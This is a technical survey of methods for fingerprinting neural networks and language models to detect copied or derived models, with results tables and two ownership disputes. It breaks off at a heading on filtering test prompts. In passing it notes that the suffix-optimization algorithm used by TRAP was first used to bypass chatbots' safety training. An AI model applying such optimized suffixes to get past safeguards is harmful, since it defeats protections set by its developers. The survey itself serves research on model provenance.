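# Fingerprinting neural networks and language models to verify ownership and lineage

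## What a model fingerprint is, and how image classifiers are fingerprinted

A model fingerprint is evidence that one neural network is a copy of another or was built from it. The evidence comes from the network's weights, the numbers set during training, or from the answers it gives. Owners want such evidence because training a large network is expensive and copying one is nearly free. The trained network is a file, and anyone who has the file can run the network, alter it and sell access to it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two cases from 2024 in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The same year, a team released a model called Llama3-V that they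 had derived from another group's work without credit, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

### Terms and requirements

The *source model* is the one whose owner wants to know whether somebody has copied it, and the *suspect model* is the one under test. A suspect made from the source is a *derived model*. A copier can fine-tune the source (train it further on new data), prune it (delete weights that matter little), merge it with other models, or distil it (train another network to imitate its answers). A derived model trained from the source's answers instead of its weights is a *surrogate*. Surrogates are the hardest to identify because they need not share any weights with the source. An *independent model* is one whose makers used neither the source's weights nor its answers. If a test flags an independent model, the result is a false positive, which in practice means falsely accusing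 the model's makers of copying.

A tester with white-box access can read a model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Owners always have white-box access to their own model, and the classifier methods below use it, but most of these methods need only black-box access to the suspect model.

These methods are *passive fingerprints*, in which the owner looks for something distinctive in a finished model without changing it. An *active fingerprint* is one the owner deliberately trains into the model, usually a secret question with a fixed response. Terminology varies. Some authors use "passive" and "active" for whether the tester queries the suspect model. Xu and colleagues call found fingerprints "intrinsic" and trained-in ones "invasive". *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues,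 2026) uses "fingerprint" only for what is already in the model and calls anything embedded a watermark.

A watermark, in that older sense, is a mark that the owner puts into the model during training, and it can cost accuracy. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, measured the cost of one watermark designed to survive copying: the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. An owner also cannot watermark a model that is already in circulation without retraining it. A passive fingerprint has neither problem. (Text watermarks are something else again. They mark what a language model writes, so that people can trace the text.)

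A fingerprint must not make the model worse, and passive fingerprints meet this requirement automatically because they leave the model unchanged. A fingerprint must also almost never match an independent model. It must survive ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and pruning, and preferably changes meant to escape detection. It must stay secret, since a copier who can recognise the test queries can refuse them or answer at random. Survival conflicts with avoiding false positives, because a test loose enough to match a heavily altered copy is also more likely to match an independent model.

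### Points near the decision boundary

An image classifier assigns a label to every possible picture, which divides the space of pictures into regions. The border between regions, where two labels tie for first place, is the decision boundary. Two networks trained for the same job will both label a clear photograph of a cat correctly, but their decision boundaries will differ because each training run starts from different random weights and ends with different ones. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses these differences to fingerprint a classifier.

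The network's last step produces a raw score, or logit, for each label, and the highest score wins. Write Zᵢ(x) for the score of label *i* on picture *x*. The owner takes a starting picture that the source model labels *i*, picks another label *j*, and adjusts the pixels step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

ReLU( Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k ) + ReLU( max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x) )

Here *t* runs over all labels other than *i* and *j*, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The left-hand term is zero when label *j* scores at least *k* higher than label *i*. The right-hand term is zero when no label *t* scores higher than *i*. When the sum reaches zero, the picture lies just across the decision boundary from *i*, where *j* has the highest score and *i* the second highest. The owner repeats this from different starting pictures and stores each result with the source model's label for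 it.

Such a picture is similar to an adversarial example, an input altered by optimization so that a model gives a chosen or wrong output. Makers of adversarial examples usually try to keep the alteration invisible. Cao and colleagues dropped this requirement, which let them make 100 pictures in 38 seconds. A well-known adversarial attack that distinguished copies from unrelated models about as well took more than five and a half hours.

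The number *k* sets how far past the border the picture must go, and choosing it means balancing the fingerprint's survival against false positives. When *k* is zero, the two labels may be tied, so even slight fine-tuning can flip the answer and let a real copy go undetected. When *k* is very large, the picture is so far inside the region for label *j* that independent models start to give it the same label too. On CIFAR-10, the separation between copies and independent models improved as *k* grew, then got worse.

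To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the stored pictures and compares its labels with the stored ones. The matching rate is the share of labels that agree. If it reaches some threshold, the owner treats the suspect as derived from their model.

For the CIFAR-10 trial, Cao and colleagues used 100 points. They made 15 derived models by fine-tuning, retraining and pruning the source, and compared them with 80 independent models: 50 networks of the same design trained from different random starts, 20 networks of other designs, and 10 random forests, which are not neural networks. Eleven of the 15 derived models matched the source on every point, and the lowest match was 71%, from a heavily pruned model. No independent model matched on more than 9%. Any threshold between 9% and 71%, such as 40%, therefore sorts all 95 models correctly. The wide gap matters more than the perfect score, because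 an owner will meet models unlike these 95 and needs room for error.

Every derived model in the trial started from the source's own weights. Cao and colleagues lacked the resources to test surrogates, and they named distillation as a likely way around their method.

Fingerprinting can also miss copies that do start from the source's weights. Jiang, Fang and Gong tested this in *IPCert*, a later paper that shares an author with IPGuard, by fine-tuning source models for 50 epochs on images the source had not seen. On CIFAR-10, the copy still matched on 65% of the fingerprint points, far above the 14% of the closest independent model. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, the copy matched on only 3%, no better than an independent model. They also showed why the fingerprint points must be kept secret. A copier who has them can calculate a small change to the weights that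 spoils the match while preserving accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 2 brought the matching rate almost to zero, whereas ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights by about 17 and left most of the match intact.

Jiang and colleagues also proposed a fix in which the tester adds random noise to the suspect model's weights many times, takes the majority label for each point, and computes the matching rate from those labels. This gives a provable lower bound on the matching rate for any change to the weights below a certain size. But the tester must be able to alter the suspect model's weights, so black-box access is no longer enough.

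### Copies trained from the source model's answers

A surrogate can start from random weights, so its border need not follow the source's border point by point. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) relies on a resemblance that should persist anyway. A surrogate learns from the source's labels, which are sometimes wrong, while an independent model learns from true labels. Some of the source's weaknesses should therefore pass to its surrogates but not to independent models. The paper calls an adversarial example that exploits such a weakness *conferrable*.

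They score each candidate picture as follows:

Transfer(surrogates) × (1 − Transfer(independent models))

Transfer is the share of a group of models that give the picture its intended wrong label. A picture scores 1 only if all the surrogates and none of the independent models give it that label. It scores zero if every model does, or if no surrogate does.

To compute the score, the owner has to train both kinds of model. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 surrogates on pictures labelled by the source model, and 18 independent models on the same pictures with their true labels. They combined these into one large ensemble, searched for small pixel changes that raised the score, and kept only pictures that scored at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, a picture reaches that cut-off only if it fools every surrogate and no independent model, because a single exception in either group lowers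 the score to 17/18, or about 0.944.

The perfect result on the 36 home-made models did not carry over to models outside the ensemble. In a separate measurement on those models, the average score was 0.49 at the smallest pixel change Lukas and colleagues tried, because the pictures fooled surrogates 85% of the time and independent models 42% of the time. They think a larger ensemble would help. They also noticed that many of the pictures lead a model to label a cat as a dog or a car as a truck, which are mistakes any classifier is prone to make. The threshold therefore has to be high. At the pixel change they used for most tests, it was 75%, and the average gap between surrogates and independent models was about 30 percentage points, roughly a third of the average gap in IPGuard's easier trial.

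The gap was still enough to separate the two groups. Separation is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or ROC AUC. The curve plots the share of derived models a test catches against the share of independent ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. On retrained CIFAR-10 surrogates that were not used to make the fingerprint, conferrable examples reached 1.0 and IPGuard 0.63. IPGuard did poorly because its matching rates were almost the same for surrogates (about 18%) and independent models (about 16%). The perfect score comes from a comparison on only ten unseen models, though, and the method scored lower when others reran it, as the table below shows.

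Two attacks removed the fingerprint without reducing the surrogate's accuracy. In adversarial training, the copier trains the surrogate on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. The fingerprint consists of such examples, so it is not surprising that the average matching rate dropped to 15%. The surrogate's accuracy was 89.75%, against the source's 89.30%. In transfer learning, the copier takes a network already trained on a different picture collection and finishes its training on CIFAR-10 pictures labelled by the source. Such a network passed 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, perhaps too soon to learn the source's distinctive mistakes. When the copier had only pictures from a related collection instead of CIFAR-10, the fingerprint survived.

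The results on secrecy were better. When the pixel changes were small, a detector trained to distinguish fingerprint queries from normal images reached an AUC of only 0.67, which is too unreliable for a copier who also has to serve paying customers.

### Relations between answers, and traces of training data

Both of these methods compare labels, so they don't work once a copier retrains the network for a task with different labels. A classifier of dog breeds, for example, has no label for "truck". *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares distances instead. It pairs each normal picture with an adversarial version and records how far apart a model's two outputs are. The resulting list has one distance per pair, whatever the model's labels mean, so two models can be compared by the cosine similarity of their lists. On a benchmark of 144 pairs of models in which one was built from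 the other, ModelDiff scored the true pair above all 71 unrelated comparison pairs in 91.7% of cases. The 12 failures were the benchmark's 12 surrogates that had a different architecture from the source and were trained only on its outputs. ModelDiff also cannot tell which of two similar models came first, which limits its use in settling ownership.

Guan and colleagues extend the comparison to every pair of inputs in a method they call sample correlation, or SAC. For *n* pictures, they build an *n*-by-*n* table showing how similar the source model's outputs are for each pair. They build the same table for the suspect model and take the average absolute difference between the two. A small difference is evidence of copying. SAC doesn't need adversarial examples. The test pictures are either ordinary ones that the source and a few surrogates misclassify, or collages made by pasting a patch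 of one picture into another. Ordinary pictures that the source classifies correctly are less useful for detecting copying, because competent classifiers tend to group them in the same way. In Guan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the average ROC AUC was 0.94 with unselected ordinary pictures and 0.99 with collages.

Guan and colleagues compared the four methods below on CIFAR-10. The figures are ROC AUC, except in the last row.

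| What the copier did | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC, misclassified pictures | SAC, collages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned all layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained a surrogate on the source's labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained a surrogate on the source's probabilities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained a surrogate, then trained it adversarially | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
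| Seconds to prepare the fingerprint | 456 | 25,537 | 2,380 | 4 |

Guan and colleagues ran this comparison on their own method, SAC, so the results should be read with some caution, but the row on adversarial training agrees with what Lukas and colleagues had found about their own method. If the suspect model returns only a label, without probabilities, and the copier has retrained every layer for a new task, SAC's AUC drops to 0.0, meaning that the test ranks every independent model as more likely to be a copy than any actual copy. Guan and colleagues left the choice of a good threshold to later work. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) extends the method to face recognition.

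*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) starts from the training data instead. Training tends to push a model's border away from the examples it learned from, so a model should be slightly more certain about those examples than about new ones of the same kind. A copy derived from the source model should show the same bias towards the source's private training set. To measure certainty without access to the model's internals, the tester adds increasing noise to a picture in a random direction until the label changes. The amount of noise needed approximates the margin, the picture's distance from the border. The owner measures this for private and public pictures, converts the distances into scores with a small trained model, and runs a statistical test for a difference between the two sets of scores. The bias is too faint to detect on one picture but can be detected across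 many. Maini and colleagues report more than 99% confidence in detecting copies after revealing about 50 private pictures, and the test did not flag the independent model they included as a control.

The test result is evidence about data as much as about models. A model trained on a stolen copy of the training set, without any use of the source model, would also fail the test. Maini and colleagues count that as theft, but by the definitions used here, such a model is independent of the source.

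The more damaging objection concerns innocent people with similar data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, showed that the test can flag a model whose maker trained it on entirely separate examples drawn from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues had supported their method with a proof for a simple linear classifier, whose inputs contain *D* dimensions of pure noise. Szyller and colleagues redid the calculation for an owner who reveals only *k* of *m* private examples, in a setting with a weak signal, and found this chance of a false positive:

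1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance of a false accusation is one half when the bracket is zero and shrinks as the bracket grows. Setting *k* equal to *m* gives the error rate in the original proof, which therefore applies, in effect, to an owner who reveals the whole training set. With *D* at 10, revealing 10,000 examples still leaves a 31% chance of a false accusation, and revealing only a handful leaves a chance close to one half. A large *D* would make the test reliable, but in the same setting it makes the classifier inaccurate. At 1,000 noise dimensions, accuracy cannot exceed about 62%.

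A linear toy model does not settle what happens with real networks, but Szyller and colleagues also proved a version of the result for non-linear models and observed confident false positives in black-box experiments. The original evidence that dataset inference avoids such errors comes from very few control models. Szyller and colleagues also found that a thief could escape detection by training adversarially on the stolen data, though this lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 13 percentage points. Before using dataset inference in a dispute, an owner would at least need to run it on several models that others trained on similar data.

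These are all early methods, and none became a standard. *Misclassification-driven Fingerprinting for DNNs Using Frequency-aware GANs* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.98 under removal attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, but describes the field's techniques as "in their early stages". By 2026 much of the work had moved to language models. Adversarial inputs are used there too, in the form of prompts. When a model's weights are published, the tester can often read them directly instead of querying the model.

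## Comparing the weights and internal activations of language models

The obvious way to compare two language models' weights is to check whether the corresponding numbers match. This works on an ordinary fine-tuned copy, but a copier can defeat it without retraining by switching to one of the many other sets of weights that produce exactly the same answers.

### How a copier can disguise the weights

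Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output. The first unit multiplies the input by 1 and the second multiplies it by 4. Each unit outputs its result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is 2 times the first unit's output minus 2 times the second's. For an input of 1, the units output 1 and 4, so the network's output is 2 − 8 = −6.

Swapping the two units while keeping each one's connections attached changes the weights, read in order, from (1, 4, 2, −2) to (4, 1, −2, 2), but the output stays the same for every input. The usual way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here its numerator is 1×4 + 4×1 + 2×(−2) + (−2)×2 = 0, so two versions of the same network look unrelated. Layers in real language models have thousands of hidden units, and someone who copies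 a model can put them in any order.

Transformers, the design behind most language models, allow another disguise. Each layer has an attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on the others. It uses two weight matrices, Q and K, but only their product QKᵀ affects the result. A copier can therefore choose any invertible matrix C, such as a rotation, and replace Q with QC and K with K(C⁻¹)ᵀ. Both matrices now look different, but the product is QCC⁻¹Kᵀ, which is still QKᵀ. (Many models encode word order in a way that restricts the choice of C, but some freedom remains.)

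### Products of weights that survive the disguise

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, first compared models whose weights nobody had disguised. They joined all of each model's weights into one long list and compared it with the list for LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta. Ten models derived from LLaMA-7B had cosine similarities above 0.99, while four independent models scored below 0.02. The weights have largely settled by the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, and later training barely changes their overall direction. Independent models start from different random numbers, and long random lists are almost always close to perpendicular.

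They also checked whether a copier could change the direction by training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty for similarity to the original weights, and the model's scores on standard tests fell towards random guessing as the similarity fell. Reordering costs the copier nothing, however, so HuRef compares products of matrices in which the disguises cancel out:

X Q Kᵀ Xᵀ,  X V O Xᵀ,  X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ

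V and O are the other two attention matrices, and W₁ and W₂ are the two matrices of the layer's feed-forward part, which works like the two-unit network above. X holds the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). If a copier reorders the embedding dimensions with a matrix P and also applies C, then X becomes XP, Q becomes P⁻¹QC, and K becomes P⁻¹K(C⁻¹)ᵀ. When the tester multiplies them together, P and C cancel with their inverses, so the first product doesn't change.

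HuRef uses only the last two layers and only the rarest tokens in a standard collection of text, because later training changes those tokens' embeddings least. The average similarity of the products was 0.94 among LLaMA-7B and 13 models derived from it, and 0.004 among 28 independent models. In another trial, HuRef picked the right base model out of 18 for all 51 derived models.

A company that keeps its weights private may not want to publish these products either, since they reveal details such as the width of the network. HuRef therefore converts them into a picture of a dog. A small network turns the products into a list of numbers resembling random noise, and an image generator turns that list into the dog, so that similar products give similar dogs. The company also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that it computed the picture from the weights it committed to.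 The proof reveals nothing about the weights. In a study, 72 people identified related models from the pictures with about 95% accuracy. But Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the generator sometimes draws similar dogs for dissimilar models, so the numerical similarity is better evidence, and a company can prove that with a zero-knowledge proof too.

### Activations on the same inputs

A tester can compare activations instead of weights. Activations are the values that the hidden units take while the model reads a text. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the source and suspect models the same *m* texts and record the activations of one layer in each. Let A be the source's table of activations, with one row per text and one column per hidden unit, and let B be the suspect's table. The tester computes AAᵀ, an *m*-by-*m* table showing how similar the source's activations are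 for each pair of texts, and BBᵀ, the equivalent table for the suspect. Sample correlation applies the same idea to classifiers' outputs.

The score that compares the two tables is called centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(A, B) = HSIC(A, B) / √( HSIC(A, A) × HSIC(B, B) )

HSIC(A, B) = tr( AAᵀ H BBᵀ H ) / (m − 1)²

H subtracts the averages from each table, and tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In effect, HSIC multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Reordering or rotating the hidden units leaves AAᵀ, and therefore the score, unchanged. The two models can have different numbers of hidden units because both tables are *m*-by-*m*.

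Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions and the 18th layer, and found average scores of 0.997 between Llama-2-7B and models derived from it, and 0.22 between Llama-2-7B and unrelated models. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training a derivative of Llama 2 on hundreds of billions more tokens, still scored 0.996. HuRef's products had dropped to 0.23 on the same model.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) later showed in *AWM* that unrelated models can also score highly on REEF. They compared 20 independent models in 90 pairs. The average score was 0.42 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones, but many pairs exceeded 0.8 and some exceeded 0.95. CKA tends to overstate similarity when there are few inputs, which may partly explain the high scores. Models that learn from similar text may also represent it in similar ways. A high REEF score is therefore weak evidence of copying unless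 the tester knows how comparable independent models score.

AWM, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, applies a corrected version of CKA to the weights themselves. It first matches the embedding dimensions of the two models to undo any reordering, then compares their Q and K matrices layer by layer. CKA ignores rotations, so the tester does not have to work out which rotation the copier used. The highest score among the 90 unrelated model pairs was 0.015.

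The trial also included 60 derived models, ten for each of six kinds of change. The table shows the share of derived models that each method detected with its threshold set to a 1% false positive rate on the unrelated pairs.

| How the derived model was made | HuRef | REEF | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Long further pretraining | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | 90% | 0% | 100% |
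| Adding images, video or audio | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Pruning | 80% | 0% | 100% |

AWM detected some models that HuRef missed, including Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. Finding no false positives among 90 unrelated pairs does not establish a very low false positive rate. Even if the pairs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and these pairs reuse the same 20 models. The wide gap between the scores of related and unrelated models is a better reason for confidence.

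### Exact p-values

All these methods require the tester to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on which unrelated models are available for comparison. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this by calculating a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the two models were independent. They call two models independent if they started from independently chosen random weights.

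Their calculation assumes that the source model's training procedure treats all the hidden units in a layer alike. If somebody reordered the units before training, the result should be the same trained network with its units reordered. Standard training methods meet this condition, but one that gave unit 7 a higher learning rate than unit 8 because of its position would not. Under this assumption, every possible order of the source's units was equally likely.

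An independent suspect should therefore resemble the source no more in its original order than in a shuffled one. In a derived model, by contrast, unit 7 still resembles the source's unit 7, and shuffling destroys the match. The tester measures the similarity of the two models, shuffles the source's units many times, measures the similarity again after each shuffle, and computes:

p = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffles)

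Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffled copies of the original model. If none is as similar to the suspect as the original is, p = (1 + 0)/(1 + 99) = 0.01. If 37 are at least as similar, p = 38/100 = 0.38, which is no evidence of copying. With 99 shuffles, p cannot go below 0.01 however obvious the copying is. Reaching 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles.

Repeated comparisons are slow on large models, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster test. They match each hidden unit in one model to a similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units come in the same order. With thousands of units in each layer, a shared order is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, so the p-value can be tiny. Neither test assumes anything about how the suspect model was trained, so the source model's owner can trust a low p-value without trusting the suspect's maker.

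Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama-7B. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related and 141 were independent. All 69 related pairs had very small p-values, or 0.01 where the test used 99 shuffles, which is the minimum for that number. Llama 2 and the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, had p-values of 0.98 on the shuffling test and 0.60 and 0.25 on two versions of the faster test. Comparing the models' output probabilities was much less reliable. CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2, but its output probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than the original LLaMA's did. The faster test also linked Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B.

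A p-value threshold of 0.01 is too loose for searching through many models, because it would flag, on average, one or two of 141 independent pairs by chance. The faster test produces much smaller p-values, so such searches can use a stricter threshold.

A copier can defeat both tests by shuffling the suspect's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues developed a variant that still works after shuffling. It relies on the feed-forward layers in many modern language models, which compute a "gate" value and an "up" value for each hidden unit and multiply them. A copier has to shuffle both sets of values in the same way, or the layer's output will change. The tester matches the units of the two models using only the gate values, then again using only the up values. The two matchings agree if the suspect is derived from the source, but there is no reason to expect agreement if the models are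 independent.

This variant also works on models with different architectures. If a layer lacks gate and up values, the tester trains a small network with those values to imitate the layer, then compares the imitations. The method can also identify which layers a copier reused. Zhu and colleagues traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the Llama 3.1-8B layers that Meta had pruned to make them. When they retrained individual feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 derivative from scratch, the test still detected its relation to Llama 2. The result is no longer a proven p-value, although it behaved like one on the 141 independent pairs.

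### Traces of the random start

An independent model here means one with a different random start, so it would help to detect the random start itself. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SeedPrints* that even an untrained model, given random input, is biased towards some tokens and against others. These biases depend on the seed, the number that determines the model's initial random weights. Training changes the biases greatly but leaves a faint trace of them.

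SeedPrints feeds both models the same random inputs and finds the outputs that each model ranks lowest on average. For each output on both lists, it checks whether the same inputs tend to raise or lower that output in both models. In one experiment, the correlation between a model's responses to the inputs before and after training was only about 0.006, but across 10,000 inputs it stayed above the level expected by chance. In tests on small models, all four trained models matched their own random starting weights with p-values below 0.01, while comparisons between models from different seeds gave p-values above 0.2.

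The method also distinguished related models from unrelated ones after further training on children's stories or computer code, whereas REEF missed both related models. Tong and colleagues report that their method matched the best existing method on a benchmark of larger public models. But the trace is so faint that a tester needs many inputs and a careful statistical test to find it.

### A weight signature visible through an API

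Some information about the weights can leak through an API, the interface through which customers query a model. A language model's last step multiplies a list of *d* hidden values by a matrix W to get a logit, or raw score, for each of the *v* tokens in its vocabulary. Usually *d* is much smaller than *v* (in Llama-2-7B, they are 4,096 and 32,000), so every list of logits the model can produce lies in the same *d*-dimensional slice of a *v*-dimensional space. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck, and W determines the slice. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson et al., 2024) showed that a customer who collects enough outputs can work out the slice and use it as a signature. Log-probabilities also work, because they differ from the logits only by a constant added to every entry. Reordering or rotating the hidden values does not move the slice, but retraining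 W does, so the signature is better at identifying a particular version of a model than its distant descendants. The signature can also be forged, because anyone who knows the slice can adjust another model's outputs to lie within it. A provider can make the signature harder to extract by restricting what the API returns.

### Two disputes

On 2 June 2024, a GitHub user accused the Llama3-V project of taking much of its work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model for images and text from the Chinese group OpenBMB. OpenBMB pointed out that Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips, a skill OpenBMB's model had learned from unpublished data. The Llama3-V team withdrew the model, so the dispute did not have to be settled by a statistical test.

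In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, a model with several alternative feed-forward parts in each layer. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had made it by "upcycling", which means copying an ordinary model's layers into that design and training further. Huawei denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model.

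The accusation rests mainly on the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices. Yoon and colleagues computed it for every layer, which gives four curves per model that show how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and calculated how closely those of different models correlate. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models they compared were between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward weights also had similar curves. As a check, they showed that the curves stay similar in several models whose derivation is public, including one that Alibaba had upcycled.

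Unrelated models can score just as high on this statistic. When Tong and colleagues ran it on small models, two trained from different random starts scored 0.950, while a true descendant trained further on computer code scored only 0.489. This shows that the statistic can respond to a shared design or training method as well as to copying. It does not show that 0.927 is an ordinary score for large models, because Yoon and colleagues had warned that the method may not work on models with fewer than a billion parameters. The curves also tend to be smooth, so neighbouring layers are not independent evidence, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance.

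The correlation is a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it does not establish that Huawei copied Qwen. AWM would be a stronger test, as would Zhu and colleagues' variant for altered architectures, since they compare whole matrices or individual units instead of one number per matrix. Both can handle mixtures of experts in principle, and Pangu's weights are public. AWM's trial included ten upcycled models but not Pangu.

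### Why these tests cannot settle a distillation accusation

If a distilled network starts from fresh random weights, none of its hidden units come from the source model, so the two share no unit order, weight direction or random start to detect. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a model as independent. If the copier starts from a third model's weights instead, a weight test will link the distilled network to that third model but won't show which model's answers it learned from.

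Activations, like weights, provide weak evidence of distillation, although a network that learns to imitate another could come to represent text in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues tested REEF on FuseLLM-7B, whose makers trained Llama-2-7B to imitate the output probabilities of other models as well as its own. FuseLLM-7B scored 0.9996 against Llama-2-7B, whose weights it inherited, but only 0.67 and 0.62 against two models it had imitated. They count those two scores as successful detections, yet many unrelated pairs in the AWM trial scored above 0.8. Evidence of distillation therefore has to come mainly from a model's answers, as it does with conferrable examples for image classifiers.

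## Identifying a language model from its answers

The owner of a language model uses black-box tests to check whether a suspect model is derived from it, and the customer of an online service uses them to check whether the service runs the model it advertises. The owner can use their own model's weights to design the test prompts, but the customer usually has no access to weights and has to compare the service's answers with those of the genuine model.

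Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) found in *TRAP* that Mixtral-8x7B, a Mistral model, identified itself as Meta's BlenderBot 3.0, and that OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be GPT-4. They think this happens because developers train models on other models' answers. An operator can also dictate the reply in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message. One such prompt made GPT-4 Turbo claim to be Claude.

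### Prompts with a chosen answer

TRAP identifies a model by asking it for a random number, with a prompt tuned so that the source model gives a particular one. The owner picks a target, such as 3149, and writes a request for a random string of four digits, followed by a suffix of arbitrary tokens. The greedy coordinate gradient algorithm, first used to bypass chatbots' safety training, then improves the suffix. In each round it uses the source model's gradients to find promising token swaps, tries them, and keeps one that makes the target answer more probable. After up to 1,500 rounds the suffix is still gibberish, but the source model nearly always answers 3149. An independent model should give that answer only about once in 10,000 tries, as if it were picking four digits at random, because the suffix wasn't tuned on it.

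This only works if the suffix contains no clues to the answer, so TRAP bans digits and 445 words associated with numbers. When Gubri and colleagues banned only digits, one suffix for the target 4713 included "forty sevenones" and "XIII", and a different model, Guanaco-13B, also consistently answered 4713.

The test used 100 suffixes for each of three source models and sampled ten answers to each suffix. With four-digit targets, the source models gave the right number 95.2%, 97.0% and 100% of the time, and the false positive rate was between 0.01% and 0.20%. With five digits, two of the three source models dropped to about 76%, while the reported false positive rate fell to 0.001%, which is the chance of guessing five digits. The test collected about 1,000 answers from each of nine other models, far too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000.

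Some system prompts weaken TRAP considerably. So does a high temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, although below a temperature of 1 the source model still gave the target at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for an owner looking for derived models, because Gubri and colleagues designed TRAP to recognise one exact model. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran TRAP on models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B. It detected 60% of them and wrongly flagged 50% of unrelated models. Unrelated models should almost never guess the target, so the 50% figure may depend on how Hu and colleagues turned the models' answers into a verdict.

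*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses simple factual questions instead of random numbers. The owner optimizes a prefix that makes the source model give a chosen wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. The tester then checks whether the suspect model gives the chosen wrong answers more often than any of the unrelated models tested. Jin and colleagues tested the method on existing fine-tuned models, and concluded from their own fine-tuning experiments that it would be very hard to bypass.

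Hu and colleagues designed their own method, LLMPrint, to survive changes to the model. Where TRAP needs the suspect to reproduce a whole string, LLMPrint only checks which of two tokens the suspect prefers as the first token of its answer. The owner picks a random pair of tokens and adds a suffix to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". The same algorithm as in TRAP then adjusts the suffix to make this quantity small:

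−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z⁺)

z⁺ and z⁻ are the source model's logits for the two tokens, *k* runs over every other token, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a preference for the "plus" token, and the second keeps that preference slight. Together they place the prompt near a decision boundary, as IPGuard does with pictures, because unrelated models are likely to disagree there. The third term keeps all the other tokens improbable, so that a small change to the model doesn't make a third token a likely answer. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

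About 300 such prompts give one preference each. The tester counts how many of these preferences the suspect shares, and sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the average for unrelated models. If the suspect's service returns only text, the tester sends each prompt about 100 times and records which token comes first more often. This takes about 30,000 queries, which a commercial service might limit or notice.

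Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 463 models that had been fine-tuned or otherwise trained further and 230 that had been quantized (their weights rounded to save memory), all derived from five base models. With text-only access, LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of the derived models, depending on the base model and the kind of change, and flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated ones. Many of the models it missed had become much worse at general tasks. The low false positive rate is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because the unrelated models in each test all came from the other four base models. The trial left out surrogates, so it did not test whether LLMPrint can detect distillation.

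### Filtering out the test prompts

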